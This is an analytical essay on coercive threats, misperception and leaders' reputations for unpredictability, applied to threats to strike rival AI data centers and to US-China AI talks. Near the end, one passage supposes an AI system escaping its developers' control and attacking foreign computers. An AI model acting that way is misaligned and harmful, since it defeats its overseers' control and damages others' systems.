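Suppose A's leader really will bomb B's data center unless B halts its training run, but B thinks the leader is putting on an act. B continues the run, so A strikes. B loses a data center it could have saved by halting, and the strike starts the war that A had hoped its threat would prevent.

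Suppose the leader is acting and B believes the performance. If B thinks stopping the run will prevent a strike, it may stop, as the leader hoped. But B may instead conclude that an attack is coming whatever it does, and then it will prepare for war or attack first. *Misperception and the Causes of War* lists failed coercion, conflict spirals and preemptive strikes among the ways misperception can lead to war.

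How sure B has to be before attacking first depends on what it would lose by waiting. Suppose, using invented figures, that B would lose 90 by starting a war and 100 if A started it. Attacking first is better for B only if it is more than 90 percent sure that A is about to attack. If A then acquires missiles that could kill B's leaders within minutes, B might lose 180 in a surprise attack, and the threshold falls to 50 percent.

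### Why B cannot avoid both errors

The political scientist Robert Jervis warned in *Deterrence and Perception* that deterrence policies are likely to misfire unless leaders understand how their opponents see the world. In his book on misperception, he wrote that deterrence theorists fear an aggressor will underestimate the defender's resolve, while spiral theorists expect each side to overestimate the other's hostility. The line is quoted in the SAASS Comps Prep Wiki, a set of study notes.

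The harder B's analysts try to avoid believing empty threats, the more likely they are to dismiss sincere ones, and vice versa. Suppose a leader makes 100 threats, 20 sincere and 80 for show. The analysts can demand strong evidence before believing a threat or settle for weak evidence. The invented figures below compare a leader whose sincere threats usually look different from the rest with a leader who tries to make them all look alike.

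| Leader | Evidence B requires | Sincere threats B dismisses (of 20) | Threats for show B believes (of 80) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to read | Strong | 8 | 8 |
| Easy to read | Weak | 2 | 32 |
| Deliberately ambiguous | Strong | 16 | 8 |
| Deliberately ambiguous | Weak | 2 | 64 |

With either leader, B can dismiss fewer sincere threats only by believing more empty ones. Ambiguity makes this tradeoff worse, because B dismisses twice as many sincere threats under the strict standard and believes twice as many empty ones under the loose standard. With a standard in between, B can expect more of both errors. A leader who wants to seem mad cannot easily avoid causing this confusion, because a performance that looked different from a sincere threat would not frighten anyone.

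The political scientist Keren Yarhi-Milo describes an approach to reading intentions in which observers ignore statements a leader could easily make as a bluff and watch for actions a bluffer would be reluctant to take. B would avoid many false alarms this way, but would be unready for a leader who meant what he said and prepared quietly. Military activity can be ambiguous too, because an army may move its forces in much the same way for an exercise as for an attack.

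### How messages go wrong

Leaders often say things to please voters, but foreigners hear them too. In March 1983 President Ronald Reagan told a convention of American evangelicals that the Soviet Union was an "evil empire". The historian Simon Miles points out in *The War Scare That Wasn't* that the speech also called for reducing and one day eliminating nuclear weapons, but the insult overshadowed the proposal. *Operation RYAN, Able Archer 83, and Miscalculation* (Jones, 2008) opens with Reagan's joke at a radio microphone that he had outlawed Russia forever and "we begin bombing in five minutes".

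Jervis's *Hypotheses on Misperception*, as summarized on adambrown.info, helps to explain why such remarks are misread abroad. Misunderstanding is likely when the sender and receiver of a message have different things in mind, as when a president is thinking about an election and a foreign analyst is thinking about missiles. People who have worked on a plan for a long time also find it so clear that they assume everyone else will understand it. Translation makes this worse, because a translator can convey a sentence's literal meaning more easily than whether the speaker's compatriots would take it for a boast.

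Intelligence services can pass on whatever their leaders already fear. In 1981 Yuri Andropov, the head of the KGB, the Soviet security service, told his officers that their main objective was not to miss preparations for a nuclear strike. The resulting program was called RYaN, after the Russian words for "nuclear missile attack". In February 1983 the KGB ordered agents abroad to report on such things as the level of blood in blood banks and the activities of church leaders (National Security Archive, 2018). Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was secretly working for Britain, said that KGB posts had to report alarming information even when they doubted it. Officials in Moscow who read several such reports might think that independent observers agreed, when the observers had only followed the same instructions.

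Governments also mistake accidents for policy. Jervis suggested that people tend to overestimate how hostile other states are and how coordinated their behavior is. On 1 September 1983 a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner that had strayed into Soviet airspace, killing all 269 people on board. The head of the KGB's foreign intelligence arm said afterwards that the Soviets had been "absolutely convinced" the plane was on a reconnaissance mission.

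### The war scare of 1983

By then the Soviets had other reasons to be nervous. American warships had been sailing close to Soviet waters and launching aircraft that flew toward Soviet airspace and turned back at the last minute. An internal history by the US National Security Agency says "these actions were calculated to induce paranoia, and they did". NATO was also about to deploy Pershing II missiles in West Germany. Andropov, who had become Soviet leader in November 1982, thought the missiles could reach Soviet territory in about six minutes.

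Reagan's national security adviser, Robert McFarlane, recalled that the president wanted to build up American strength and credibility in his first term and return to diplomacy in his second. That is not a madman strategy, but it left Andropov with the uncertainty such a strategy is supposed to create. Andropov told Dobrynin in private, "Reagan is unpredictable. You should expect anything from him." He also told allied leaders that it was hard to tell blackmail from "a genuine readiness to take the final step".

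In early November 1983 NATO held Able Archer 83, an annual exercise in which headquarters staff rehearsed the release of nuclear weapons. According to a British report quoted by the National Security Archive (2025), that year's exercise used new message formats, and for the first time the players simulated moving from normal readiness through the various stages of alert. Soviet air force units in East Germany and Poland went on heightened alert. American eavesdroppers reported in December that the alert had included "preparations for immediate use of nuclear weapons".

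Leonard Perroots, the intelligence chief of the US Air Force in Europe, saw part of this evidence at the time. When his commander asked whether to raise the readiness of real American forces, Perroots advised him to wait. In a 1989 memorandum, he asked what might have happened if the Americans had responded with an alert of their own. The State Department published the memorandum in a history volume in 2021 but has since deleted it.

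Historians disagree about how close this came to war. American intelligence agencies judged in 1984 that Soviet leaders saw no real danger of imminent conflict, and dismissed Soviet statements to the contrary as propaganda. Gordievsky later said that during the exercise Moscow sent telegrams describing an alert at American bases as a possible countdown to nuclear war. In 1990 the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a panel of outside advisers, concluded after more than 75 interviews that the Soviets had been "genuinely worried by Able Archer", and that the United States might have put relations on "a hair trigger".

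Miles thinks the board was wrong. He argues that RYaN could not have sounded the alarm because it was still a research project on using computers to analyze intelligence, and its designers did not settle their list of 292 indicators until 1986. East German officers knew the script of the exercise in advance. A spy at NATO headquarters reported no sign of preparations for war, and Soviet listeners were confident they would recognize a real order to release nuclear weapons. By Miles's account, the Soviet-bloc alert ended on 9 November, just as the exercise reached the stage of nuclear use. The Politburo, the Soviet Union's ruling committee, discussed domestic business when it met the following week.

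Miles also cites a false alarm in September, when a Soviet warning system reported a mass launch of American missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, immediately judged the report false, and the General Staff agreed with him. Commanders who really expected a surprise attack would probably have disputed his judgment.

The evidence on the other side includes an article in *Pravda* by the Soviet defense minister, Dmitry Ustinov, eight days after the exercise. He wrote that NATO's maneuvers were becoming hard to tell from a real deployment for aggression. This may have been propaganda, but a confidential military journal for Soviet officers repeated the warning the following February. The Archive adds that Andropov was governing from a hospital bed, so the Politburo minutes may omit the important discussions. Miles replies that Andropov's bodyguards remembered no emergency visits.

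The participants' memories do not settle the question. Viktor Yesin, who served in the Soviet missile forces, said his units went on combat alert. "We knew that NATO was doing an exercise", he said, but they could not completely rule out a strike. A senior Soviet adviser remembered the early 1980s as "a pre-wartime period", while others denied there had ever been a war scare.

Miles has the better case about that week. Nobody has produced a Soviet document showing that leaders expected an attack under cover of Able Archer, and the Archive agrees that there is no evidence of an imminent Soviet launch. But most of his documents come from Soviet allies, because the KGB's archives remain largely closed, and retired officials may prefer not to admit to panic. The evidence that Soviet leaders feared American intentions in general is much stronger, and that fear was enough to make an accident more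 dangerous. Soviet pilots could have armed their aircraft as a precaution. If the Americans had then armed theirs in reply, each side would have seen the other making real preparations, when before there had been only an exercise.

Washington may have made the opposite mistake about Moscow. McFarlane recalled that Reagan thought the Soviets were either paranoid or "fabricating the appearance of fear" to influence him, and saw reason to ignore them either way. Reagan was more sympathetic in his diary on 18 November 1983, where he wrote that the Soviets were so "paranoid about being attacked" that the United States ought to tell them nobody intended to attack.

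### General Milley's calls to Beijing

In October 2020, General Mark Milley had to assure China that the United States was not about to attack it. Relations had deteriorated over the summer, when the United States closed the Chinese consulate in Houston and sent a cabinet member to Taiwan. A timeline in Milley's memorandum *General Milley's Engagements with the People's Liberation Army Leaders* records that Chinese scholars feared Trump would provoke a conflict to win the November election, and that Chinese state media speculated about an "October Surprise". In mid-October, the Chinese military accused the United States of preparing to attack Chinese interests in the South China Sea.

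In Axios's *Mark Milley's crisis*, an anonymous source says the Chinese were relying on "bad intelligence" and conspiracy theories. Mark Esper, the defense secretary, had his staff send a reassuring message through a back channel. He also learned that a planned deployment to Asia would begin a couple of weeks early to leave time for COVID quarantine. Chinese analysts would have seen more American planes arriving just before the election and might not have guessed why. Esper postponed the exercise until after the election.

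On 22 October Esper directed Mark Milley, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, to contact his Chinese counterpart, General Li Zuocheng. They spoke on 30 October over a secure video link, with eight other people on Milley's end. Milley later told the Senate that his message was: "Stay calm, steady, and deescalate. We are not going to attack you" (Rev, *Gen. Mark Milley Testimony on Calls with China Transcript*, 2021). He testified that he was certain Trump did not intend to attack China.

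Trump dismissed Esper on 9 November. In December the Chinese military refused to attend a maritime meeting with the Americans, and on 31 December it asked for another call with Milley. Milley and Li spoke on 8 January 2021, two days after a crowd of Trump's supporters stormed the Capitol. The riot cannot have led to the request, which came before it. Milley told the Senate that worrying intelligence prompted both calls, although he and Li had also agreed in 2019 to talk every quarter.

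Bob Woodward and Robert Costa's book *Peril* reported that Milley had told Li, "If we're going to attack, I'm going to call you ahead of time." *Milley defends call to 'very nervous' Chinese officials* (Schogol, 2021) reports Milley's own account, in which he told Li that tensions would build before any war, that senior officials on both sides would be calling each other, and that "I'll probably give you a call". This sounds less like a promise of warning than an explanation of why a surprise attack was implausible. Members of Congress disagreed about what Milley had meant, and Li presumably had to judge his words through an interpreter.

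The intelligence about China's fears remains secret, though Milley said there was a lot of it and that it had reached the president's daily briefing. Beijing's public complaints are weaker evidence, because it might have accused the Americans of planning an attack to discourage their patrols, even if no one in Beijing believed the accusation. The Chinese may also have feared an attack without thinking Trump irrational, since a president who calculated carefully and cared only about winning the election might start a crisis in October. But a government that considered Trump capable of anything would have found it harder to dismiss the rumor.

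It is also unclear how much the calls helped. Reports that the Chinese military was lowering its readiness came on 30 January, three weeks after the second call, but by then Joe Biden had been president for ten days.

### When officials restrain their leader

Esper and Milley tried to correct a mistaken fear by reassuring the adversary and delaying a military activity. Officials can also insist on extra checks. On 8 January, House Speaker Nancy Pelosi asked Milley about the president's ability to launch nuclear weapons. He told her that the president alone can authorize a launch but does not carry it out alone, and that he was not qualified to judge the president's mental health. He then reviewed the launch procedures with his staff.

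Such actions make an adversary less likely to expect an attack that nobody has planned, but also more likely to dismiss a sincere threat. If Trump had decided in November 2020 to threaten China over Taiwan, General Li would have had Milley's recent assurance that no attack was coming.

An adversary may also conclude that if senior officials feel they must reassure foreigners about their president, perhaps they are frightened of him too. In the earlier invented example, B stopped its training run because it thought A's leader 25 percent likely to be mad. Suppose the officials' behavior raises that figure to 35 percent, but also persuades B that they would block half of a mad leader's orders. B's expected loss from carrying on falls from 24 to about 17, which is less than the 20 it would lose by stopping. B is therefore less inclined to obey, even though it now thinks the leader is more likely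 to be mad.

Milley's defenders thought he had acted prudently. Senator Angus King said he had done the country "a significant service", and Senator Jack Reed said that reducing international tensions was part of his job, according to Marianas Variety's *Under fierce Republican attack, General Milley defends calls with China*. They could point out that a misunderstanding might have started a war that neither government wanted, and that if Trump had no plan to attack, Milley did not undermine him by saying so.

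Critics saw a threat to civilian control of the military, the principle that officers obey elected leaders. Senator Marco Rubio accused Milley of working to "actively undermine" the president, and said Milley had set a dangerous precedent by treating the military's judgment as more stable than its civilian commander's. Voters choose a president partly to decide how the country deals with its rivals. A general who makes private promises to a rival takes some of that decision away from the president, even if the promises are wise.

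This objection has little force against the October call, because a civilian defense secretary ordered it. It would be much stronger if Milley had promised to reveal an attack, but he denied making such a promise. *Axios* could not establish whether anyone told Trump or the White House about the Pentagon's reassurances that October. That matters because a president using the madman strategy wants the adversary to be nervous. Officials who do not know this, as the commanders who carried out Nixon's 1969 alert did not, may sincerely try to calm a fear the president created on purpose.

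The president could tell his officials that the madness is an act, but then more people would know, and one of them might reveal it. Or he could appoint officials who never contradict him. That would make his threats more believable, but the next time a rival mistook an exercise for an attack, fewer people in his government would be willing to correct the mistake.

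## What unpredictability would do to threats against AI facilities

In late August 2026 the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, published *Superpowers and AGI*, a report on how artificial general intelligence (AGI) would affect the rivalry between the United States and China. AGI usually means AI that matches people on a wide variety of tasks, a lower bar than superintelligence. The report soon prompted news sites in several countries to write about American air strikes on Chinese data centers.

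### A proposed exercise and the headlines about it

Only one of the CNAS report's nine recommendations concerns stopping China. CNAS wants Washington to hold a scenario exercise to test when and how the United States might intervene to keep China from developing AGI. Another is to open diplomatic channels with China and put AGI on the agenda.

Jacob Stokes, who wrote the report, worked on national security in the Obama administration. At an online event on 3 September, he said that the Defense Department, the National Security Agency and others should start assessing what intelligence they would need to justify extreme measures. According to the Chinese news site 观察者网 (Guancha), in *“鲁莽至极”，美智库竟提议袭击中国数据中心* (2026), the options in his report range from diplomacy and espionage to cyberattacks and military strikes on data centers, including preventive strikes before China has AGI. The Taiwanese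 outlet 愛傳媒 (I-Media) reports, in *美智庫竟把「轟炸中國AI資料中心」列入選項* (2026), that he also acknowledged such measures could drag both countries into full-scale war. He was less worried about cyberattacks, which he thought "might not provoke large-scale retaliation" (quoted in Wilkins, *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*, 2026).

Headline writers dropped most of these qualifications. Within about two weeks, *Irrer Vorschlag* (2026), on the German technology site WinFuture, called it a crazy proposal for the United States to bomb China's AGI data centers. An AI-generated entry in a database of AI incidents, OECD's *US Think Tank Proposes Military Strikes on Chinese AI Data Centers* (2026), also presented an option as a proposal. Chinese readers still had some reason for concern, even though an exercise might well conclude that the United States should never strike.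 A government that has chosen its targets and gathered the intelligence is closer to being able to attack, whatever it first intended.

William Hartung, an arms analyst at the Project on Government Oversight, a Washington nonprofit, objected to the idea itself. He warned that striking Chinese data centers would risk a shooting war between two nuclear-armed countries, and that it would be extremely reckless to strike them over how China might or might not use them in future. Guancha quoted him approvingly. It also said that a think tank's report is not a decision by the American government, but that openly discussing such strikes poisons the atmosphere.

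Hu Xijin, a former editor of the Chinese newspaper *Global Times*, was less restrained. In an article that I-Media summarizes, he wrote that China should treat a strike on its data centers as a declaration of war and respond by hitting American bases and data centers in the Asia-Pacific region, as well as targets in the United States. He wanted a larger nuclear arsenal to support this threat, which he said was meant to deter a war. Hu holds no government office, so the threat was not official. But Schelling thought everyone believes a promise to retaliate for an attack on one's own territory, and Hu did not need to sound irrational to make one.

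If an American president with a reputation for unpredictability ordered the exercise that CNAS, a think tank, recommends, Beijing would find it harder to tell whether it was only an exercise.

### Stopping while the other side carries on

No government is known to have openly threatened to bomb a rival's AI project unless it stopped, so applying the research on madness to such a threat requires inference. The demand would clearly be larger than in most of the disputes that research covers. Hendrycks and Khoja quote an objection to MAIM from Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, who argue that halting would be essentially as bad for a state as being attacked, since it would lose its program either way.

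B might lose more than its program if A keeps working on superintelligence of its own. Let R be the value to B of its training run, I the value of the installation, and F the further loss B expects if A gets superintelligence and B does not. Assume that B suffers F if it stops or if A strikes, and avoids it by finishing the run. Leaving aside the chance that A strikes after B has complied, B should stop only when

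p(R + I + F) > R + F.

In the earlier example, R was 20 and I was 80. If F is zero, B stops when it thinks the chance of a strike is above 20 percent. If F is 300, B stops only when it thinks the chance is above 80 percent, which would require it to be about 89 percent sure that A's leader was mad. A could bring the threshold back down to 20 percent by halting its own work in a way that B could verify. This would do more than any outburst, but A would have to give up the lead it may have been trying to protect.

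American policy in late 2026, however, would make it hard for Trump to claim an obsession with the single issue of superintelligence, and McManus considers single-issue obsession the most useful kind of madness. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that American AI companies had to keep their lead as the best defense against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, as Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports. If he threatened a Chinese training run while American companies continued theirs, Beijing would probably conclude that he feared Chinese power more than superintelligence. It would then expect more threats, because the next Chinese advance would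 alarm him too.

CNAS gives reasons to think the demand might be smaller than this. It finds that AGI is moving up Beijing's list of priorities but does not yet guide Chinese AI developers as it does those in Silicon Valley. It also argues that a country with AGI would not automatically dominate its rival, because it would still have to turn the technology into wealth and power. If Chinese leaders agree, they would lose less by stopping, and a moderately credible threat might be enough. But American leaders who agreed would also have less reason to risk a war over it.

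### Threatening a nuclear power for years

The more damage B can do in return, the less A's leader must seem to care about war for B to believe the threat. The leader in the earlier example thinks there is a 2 percent chance that B's superintelligence would do 1,000 units of harm to A, an expected loss of 20. If B were a weak country and the expected harm from war were 30, he would strike only if he discounted that harm by a third, as many impulsive politicians might. If B had nuclear weapons and the expected harm were 400, he would have to ignore 95 percent of it. These figures are invented. A leader that indifferent to nuclear war would alarm B about every other dispute too, and B would be less confident that stopping one training run would keep it safe.

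Beijing can also compare this persona with Trump's record. He bombed Iran but held summits with nuclear-armed North Korea, and he cut his tariffs on China soon after it retaliated. By September 2026, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), he was "remarkably warm" to Xi in Washington. Chinese analysts could reasonably infer that Trump takes account of the harm their country can do. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because a tariff dispute is a poor guide to how a president would respond to a threat to national survival, but it does concern this leader and this target.

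McManus found a benefit for strong countries whose leaders seemed slightly mad. A country shouldn't expect that benefit when it threatens a nuclear-armed rival, which can do unbearable damage even if its other forces are weaker.

A threat to strike AI facilities also has to last, because building superintelligence could take years and a government that has stopped can start again. A reputation for madness belongs to a person, and Trump's term ends in January 2029. If B thinks his successor is only 5 percent likely to be mad, then in the earlier example it expects to lose just 6.4 by resuming the run, so it resumes. A two-year delay might still be worth having. Hendrycks and Khoja hope only that MAIM will hold off destabilizing projects for some years, until governments can move to a more stable arrangement that each can verify. But an erratic leader would be a difficult partner in building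 that arrangement.

B would also risk being struck throughout those years, even after stopping the run. If B puts that risk at 5 percent a year, it reaches about 34 percent over eight years (1 − 0.95⁸), and B's expected loss from stopping rises from 20 to about 47. A single outburst in a crisis doesn't create this cumulative risk, because the crisis ends. An elected leader who kept up the act for years would also continue to suffer the domestic political damage that Schwartz found in his surveys.

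### What MIRI says deterrence requires

MIRI lists seven conditions that a policy of deterrence has to meet, and they help show that a reputation for madness could solve only a small part of the problem. MIRI does not discuss the madman theory, so the right-hand column of the table is an inference from the findings on reputations for madness.

| MIRI's condition | Probable effect if the coercer seems erratic |
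|---|---|
| The target cannot get what it wants without crossing the red line | None |
| The coercer can monitor the line | Worse, if the target hides more |
| The coercer can communicate the line clearly | Worse |
| The target believes the coercer can carry out the attack | None |
| The target believes the coercer is willing | Better |
| The threatened harm outweighs the target's gain | Better only if the target fears a wider war |
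| The target responds to costs and benefits | Worse, if fear makes it assume an attack is coming |

MIRI regards the lack of a usable red line as MAIM's main weakness. It first objects that an intelligence recursion (AI developing its own successors) comes too late to serve as the line, because a fast recursion would leave a rival little time to notice and respond. A developer could also approach a recursion through what MIRI calls "salami slicing", automating a little more research each month so that no single step seems to justify an attack.

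Drawing the line earlier, at a dangerous ability, raises other difficulties. AI models tend to improve at many things at once, so a model built to write better software may also be better at AI research. Developers cannot reliably predict what a new model will be able to do, and they can add abilities after the main training run. A foreign government has to judge a model's abilities from a distance. The talk *DoD & AGI Preparedness* contrasts AGI with nuclear weapons, which require enrichment plants and leave radiological signatures. AGI needs computing power, electricity and expertise, and dozens of facilities around the world have them.

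Inspections would help, and Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang suggested that the threat of sabotage could persuade rivals to accept them. MIRI replies that this is circular, because a state would need inspections to know whether a rival had crossed the line, but would need a believable threat to enforce the line to get the inspections. The state could avoid this problem by threatening something else, such as ordinary AI projects or assets unrelated to AI, until the rival let inspectors in. A madman could make that broader threat more believable, but he would also give the rival reason to fear that he would use the inspectors' reports to choose targets.

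Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a red line does not have to be exact. Laws often use deliberately vague words such as "reasonable" and still influence what people do, and governments can clarify a vague line by discussing particular developments as they arise. But they think a threat to sabotage a rival when it reaches "AGI" would be too vague to shape the rival's expectations, and they distinguish a recursion from research in which AI only assists people. By their standard, a threat to stop China from getting AGI, the subject of CNAS's exercise, would have to be defined much better before anyone issued it.

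Their examples are less helpful than they seem. Everyone would know if a cyberattack had blacked out half of the United States, so a vague line can work there. A court deciding what is reasonable hears both sides before it rules. With a recursion, the coercer would have to decide alone, and possibly in days, whether secret computer work in another country had passed a point the two governments had never agreed on.

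Monitoring errors can make a threat ineffective even when A's leader is obsessed with one run and intends to leave B alone once that run stops. The table gives an invented example in which the leader strikes with probability 0.90 whenever A's spies report that the run is continuing.

| A's intelligence | Chance of a report that the run continues, if it does | Chance of the same report, if B has stopped | B's expected loss if it carries on | B's expected loss if it stops |
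|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 0.80 | 0.10 | 72.0 | 27.2 |
| Fair | 0.60 | 0.30 | 54.0 | 41.6 |
| Poor | 0.50 | 0.40 | 45.0 | 48.8 |

If the threatening state has poor intelligence, B carries on, because stopping does too little to protect it from a strike. A leader who struck only on strong evidence would be less likely to hit a target that had stopped, but a leader whom others believe mad will have trouble persuading B that he waits for strong evidence.

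MIRI also doubts that attacks could do more than delay a project. In two tabletop games about the race to superintelligence, the American and Chinese teams often sabotaged each other, but both projects continued at a slower pace. MIRI's analyst had never seen a game in which espionage, cyberattacks or even missile strikes stopped AI development. A few games are weak evidence about a real war. But if the analyst is right, a reputation for madness would make B believe the threat of an attack, while B would still expect its project to survive one.

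Hendrycks and Khoja think a delay can be useful. Even a rival determined to race would have to spend money on defenses, might choose less risky methods to avoid provoking an attack, and would reveal its intentions by refusing every offer of transparency. This argument supports quiet sabotage better than it supports open strikes, which would risk nuclear war for the same delay.

### A clear line with an uncertain response

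MAIM depends on an escalation ladder, a series of increasingly serious attacks in which the target has a chance to back down after each one. Hendrycks and Khoja write that if other communication fails, the attacker can use an early attack to tell the target that it has crossed a line. This works only if B recognizes that a small attack is limited. If A's leader seems capable of anything, B may mistake a corrupted training run or a power failure at a data center for the start of a war, much as Soviet officers worried that a NATO exercise might hide a real attack.

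Unpredictability would also make it harder for A to infer B's intentions from B's response. Hendrycks and Khoja treat heavy fortification of an AI project as a sign that its owner wants dominance. Suppose A begins with a 20 percent suspicion that B is racing for dominance. If 80 percent of racers would fortify their data centers but only 20 percent of other states would, seeing fortifications should raise A's suspicion to 50 percent. Now suppose A's leader is so alarming that 90 percent of racers and 70 percent of other states would fortify. Seeing fortifications should then raise A's suspicion only to 24 percent. A would find it harder to tell cautious governments from aggressive ones because it had frightened the cautious ones into behaving the same way. If A doesn't allow for this, it may attack a cautious government.

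A could compromise by making its red line clear and leaving only its response uncertain. American policy on Taiwan works somewhat like this. As MIRI describes it, Washington is deliberately ambiguous about what it would do, but the implicit line is a large-scale Chinese attack. With AI, A might say that it will not tolerate a recursion but refuse to say whether it would respond with sabotage, a cyberattack or a missile.

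In the running example, suppose B thinks that crossing the line has a 0.20 probability of bringing no response, 0.40 of quiet sabotage (a loss of 25), 0.25 of a cyberattack (a loss of 40), and 0.15 of a strike (a loss of 100). Its expected loss is 0 + 10 + 10 + 15, or 35, so it gives up a run worth 20. The chance of a strike alone would not have been enough, since it adds only 15. Nobody has to seem mad for this to work, because B only has to be unsure which option a sensible government would choose.

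Madness might move some of the probability from no response to a strike. If ten percentage points moved, B's expected loss would rise to 45, which could deter B if it valued the run at 40. Madness might also discourage B from edging toward the line to test the response, since even a small step might set off a leader with a temper. But the compromise relies on B being safe on the permitted side of the line, so the extra fear stops helping once B suspects that the leader will ignore his own line.

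The compromise also needs a line that both sides can see. MIRI would put it much earlier than a recursion, at the making of advanced chips or the concentration of large numbers of them in data centers, which outsiders could monitor more easily. But B would then have to give up many ordinary uses of AI as well as superintelligence. If A asked for that much and kept building its own data centers, B would agree only if it were almost certain that A would attack if it refused.

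### Hiding, dispersing and hurrying

A frightened target might not wait for A's decision. Hendrycks and Khoja think a major AI project would be hard to protect. The largest data centers hold billions of dollars' worth of equipment and give off so much heat that they are difficult to put underground. Security at most AI companies was lax when they wrote in 2025, and better defenses would take time and money away from research. MIRI, by contrast, stresses that an attack is unlikely to reach all of the hardware, because different organizations may run it on many sites.

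Both could be right, because dispersal would slow B's work but also make a strike less effective and monitoring less reliable. In the earlier example, hidden sites were enough to make it safer for B to continue its work than to trust A's leader.

B could also speed up. Suppose the run needs a year, and A's leader is so erratic that B sees a 5 percent chance of a strike in any month, whatever stage the work has reached. The risk over the year is 46 percent. If B can finish in six months by skipping safety tests, the risk falls to about 26 percent. A threat tied to a clear line gives B no such reason to hurry, because working faster only brings B to the line, and the expected strike, sooner. For anyone who fears losing control of superintelligence, this may be the worst effect of unpredictability, because it would encourage B to take less care with the project that A thinks dangerous.

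Nobody has measured how an AI developer would react to such a threat, and B's companies might slow down because investors or engineers had left. But MIRI expects uncertainty about AI to make some governments more cautious and lead others to assume the worst about their rivals and take risks to escape a doom they thought inevitable.

### Threats from Beijing

China may have more reason than the United States to threaten an AI facility, because a threat to stop the leader is more useful to the state that is behind. Guancha cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that American developers are months ahead in the most advanced models. Stokes worries instead about a surprise Chinese breakthrough, perhaps helped by the country's strength in robotics.

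Xi does not have Trump's reputation for unpredictability, so a Chinese threat would have to rely on other sources of credibility, such as a clear explanation of why an American superintelligence would endanger China's survival. At the November summit in Shenzhen, Xi called for AI to remain under human control, which fits such an explanation better than opposing regulation does. But Chinese companies are also building advanced AI, so Washington could doubt his sincerity just as Beijing could doubt Trump's.

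A president's reputation for unpredictability would probably do little to protect American data centers. China could not be sure that he would answer a limited strike with a limited strike, but it would expect almost any president to retaliate for an attack on American soil. If China thought that an erratic president would use superintelligence without restraint, it would also have more reason to stop him from getting it.

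If both governments tried to seem mad, they might make war more likely without either gaining, as in Acharya and Grillo's model. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that a third country with a weak AI program, such as Russia, might prefer preventive war if it concluded that it could neither sabotage its rivals nor steal their best models.

### Data centers in the Iran war

In March 2026, soon after the United States and Israel began bombing Iran, Iran bombed Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain. The attacks show that a government will treat commercial data centers as military targets in wartime, and that a country much weaker than the United States can hit them. They support Hendrycks and Khoja's claim that such buildings are vulnerable.

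Iran's strikes on data centers are much weaker evidence about whether a government would start a war with a nuclear power to stop an AI project. Iran was already under attack, so the strikes did not expose it to a war it could otherwise have avoided. The buildings belonged to an American company but stood in two countries without nuclear weapons. Iran was also not trying to make anyone halt a training run. A closer test would be a peacetime strike on a data center inside the United States or China, which has not happened.

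The location of the facilities may matter for future threats. Chinese companies can rent computing power in other countries, and in November the US Commerce Department restricted China's access to advanced chips in overseas data centers. A government that would not dare to bomb a rival's territory might be more willing to attack facilities the rival used elsewhere. B would find that threat easier to believe, even from a leader who did not seem mad, but it could respond by bringing its most important work home.

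### What the US-China talks could promise

While strategists discussed strikes, the U.S. and Chinese governments began to talk about AI. When Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026, they told their representatives to set up a channel for further discussions, according to CNAS. Roytburg (2026) reported in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* that the first dialogue took place in September, even though Trump was rejecting AI guardrails in public.

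Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) write in *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit* that the Washington summit later that month ended without a formal agreement on AI. The summit did produce a plan for a regular dialogue and a communication channel for AI incidents. The two governments' statements quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) are nearly identical, but the White House wrote "Super Intelligence", Trump's preferred name for all AI, where the Chinese government wrote "AI". The two countries also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces, though ABC News found that the Chinese account of it gave few details.

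Bessent said on 10 November that the U.S.-China talks would cover how to assess advanced models before deployment and how to keep people in charge of them, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026). He also wanted a channel for each side to warn the other quickly about a serious incident. A week later, nobody had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

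A working line of communication between the two governments could prevent some of the mistakes that make an erratic leader dangerous. If a Chinese training run failed because of a software fault, American officials could deny having sabotaged it. If an AI system escaped its developers' control and attacked foreign computers, its government could explain that it had not ordered the attack. General Milley's calls to Beijing served a similar purpose. But the rival government would have to believe the officials who called, and believe that they knew what their president intended.

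A government cannot rely on the channel for assurance that it will be safe after halting a training run, because neither side has promised that. When Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, they agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI and discussed superintelligence without specifically defining it, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). A promise not to attack projects below some threshold would need such a definition and a way for each side to check the other's work.

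Bessent's main example of progress was an agreement that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. That might prevent an AI system from launching an attack on its own, and it would make the kind of automated threat that Schwartz and Horowitz tested harder to use, but it would not protect a data center from a president who ordered the strike himself.
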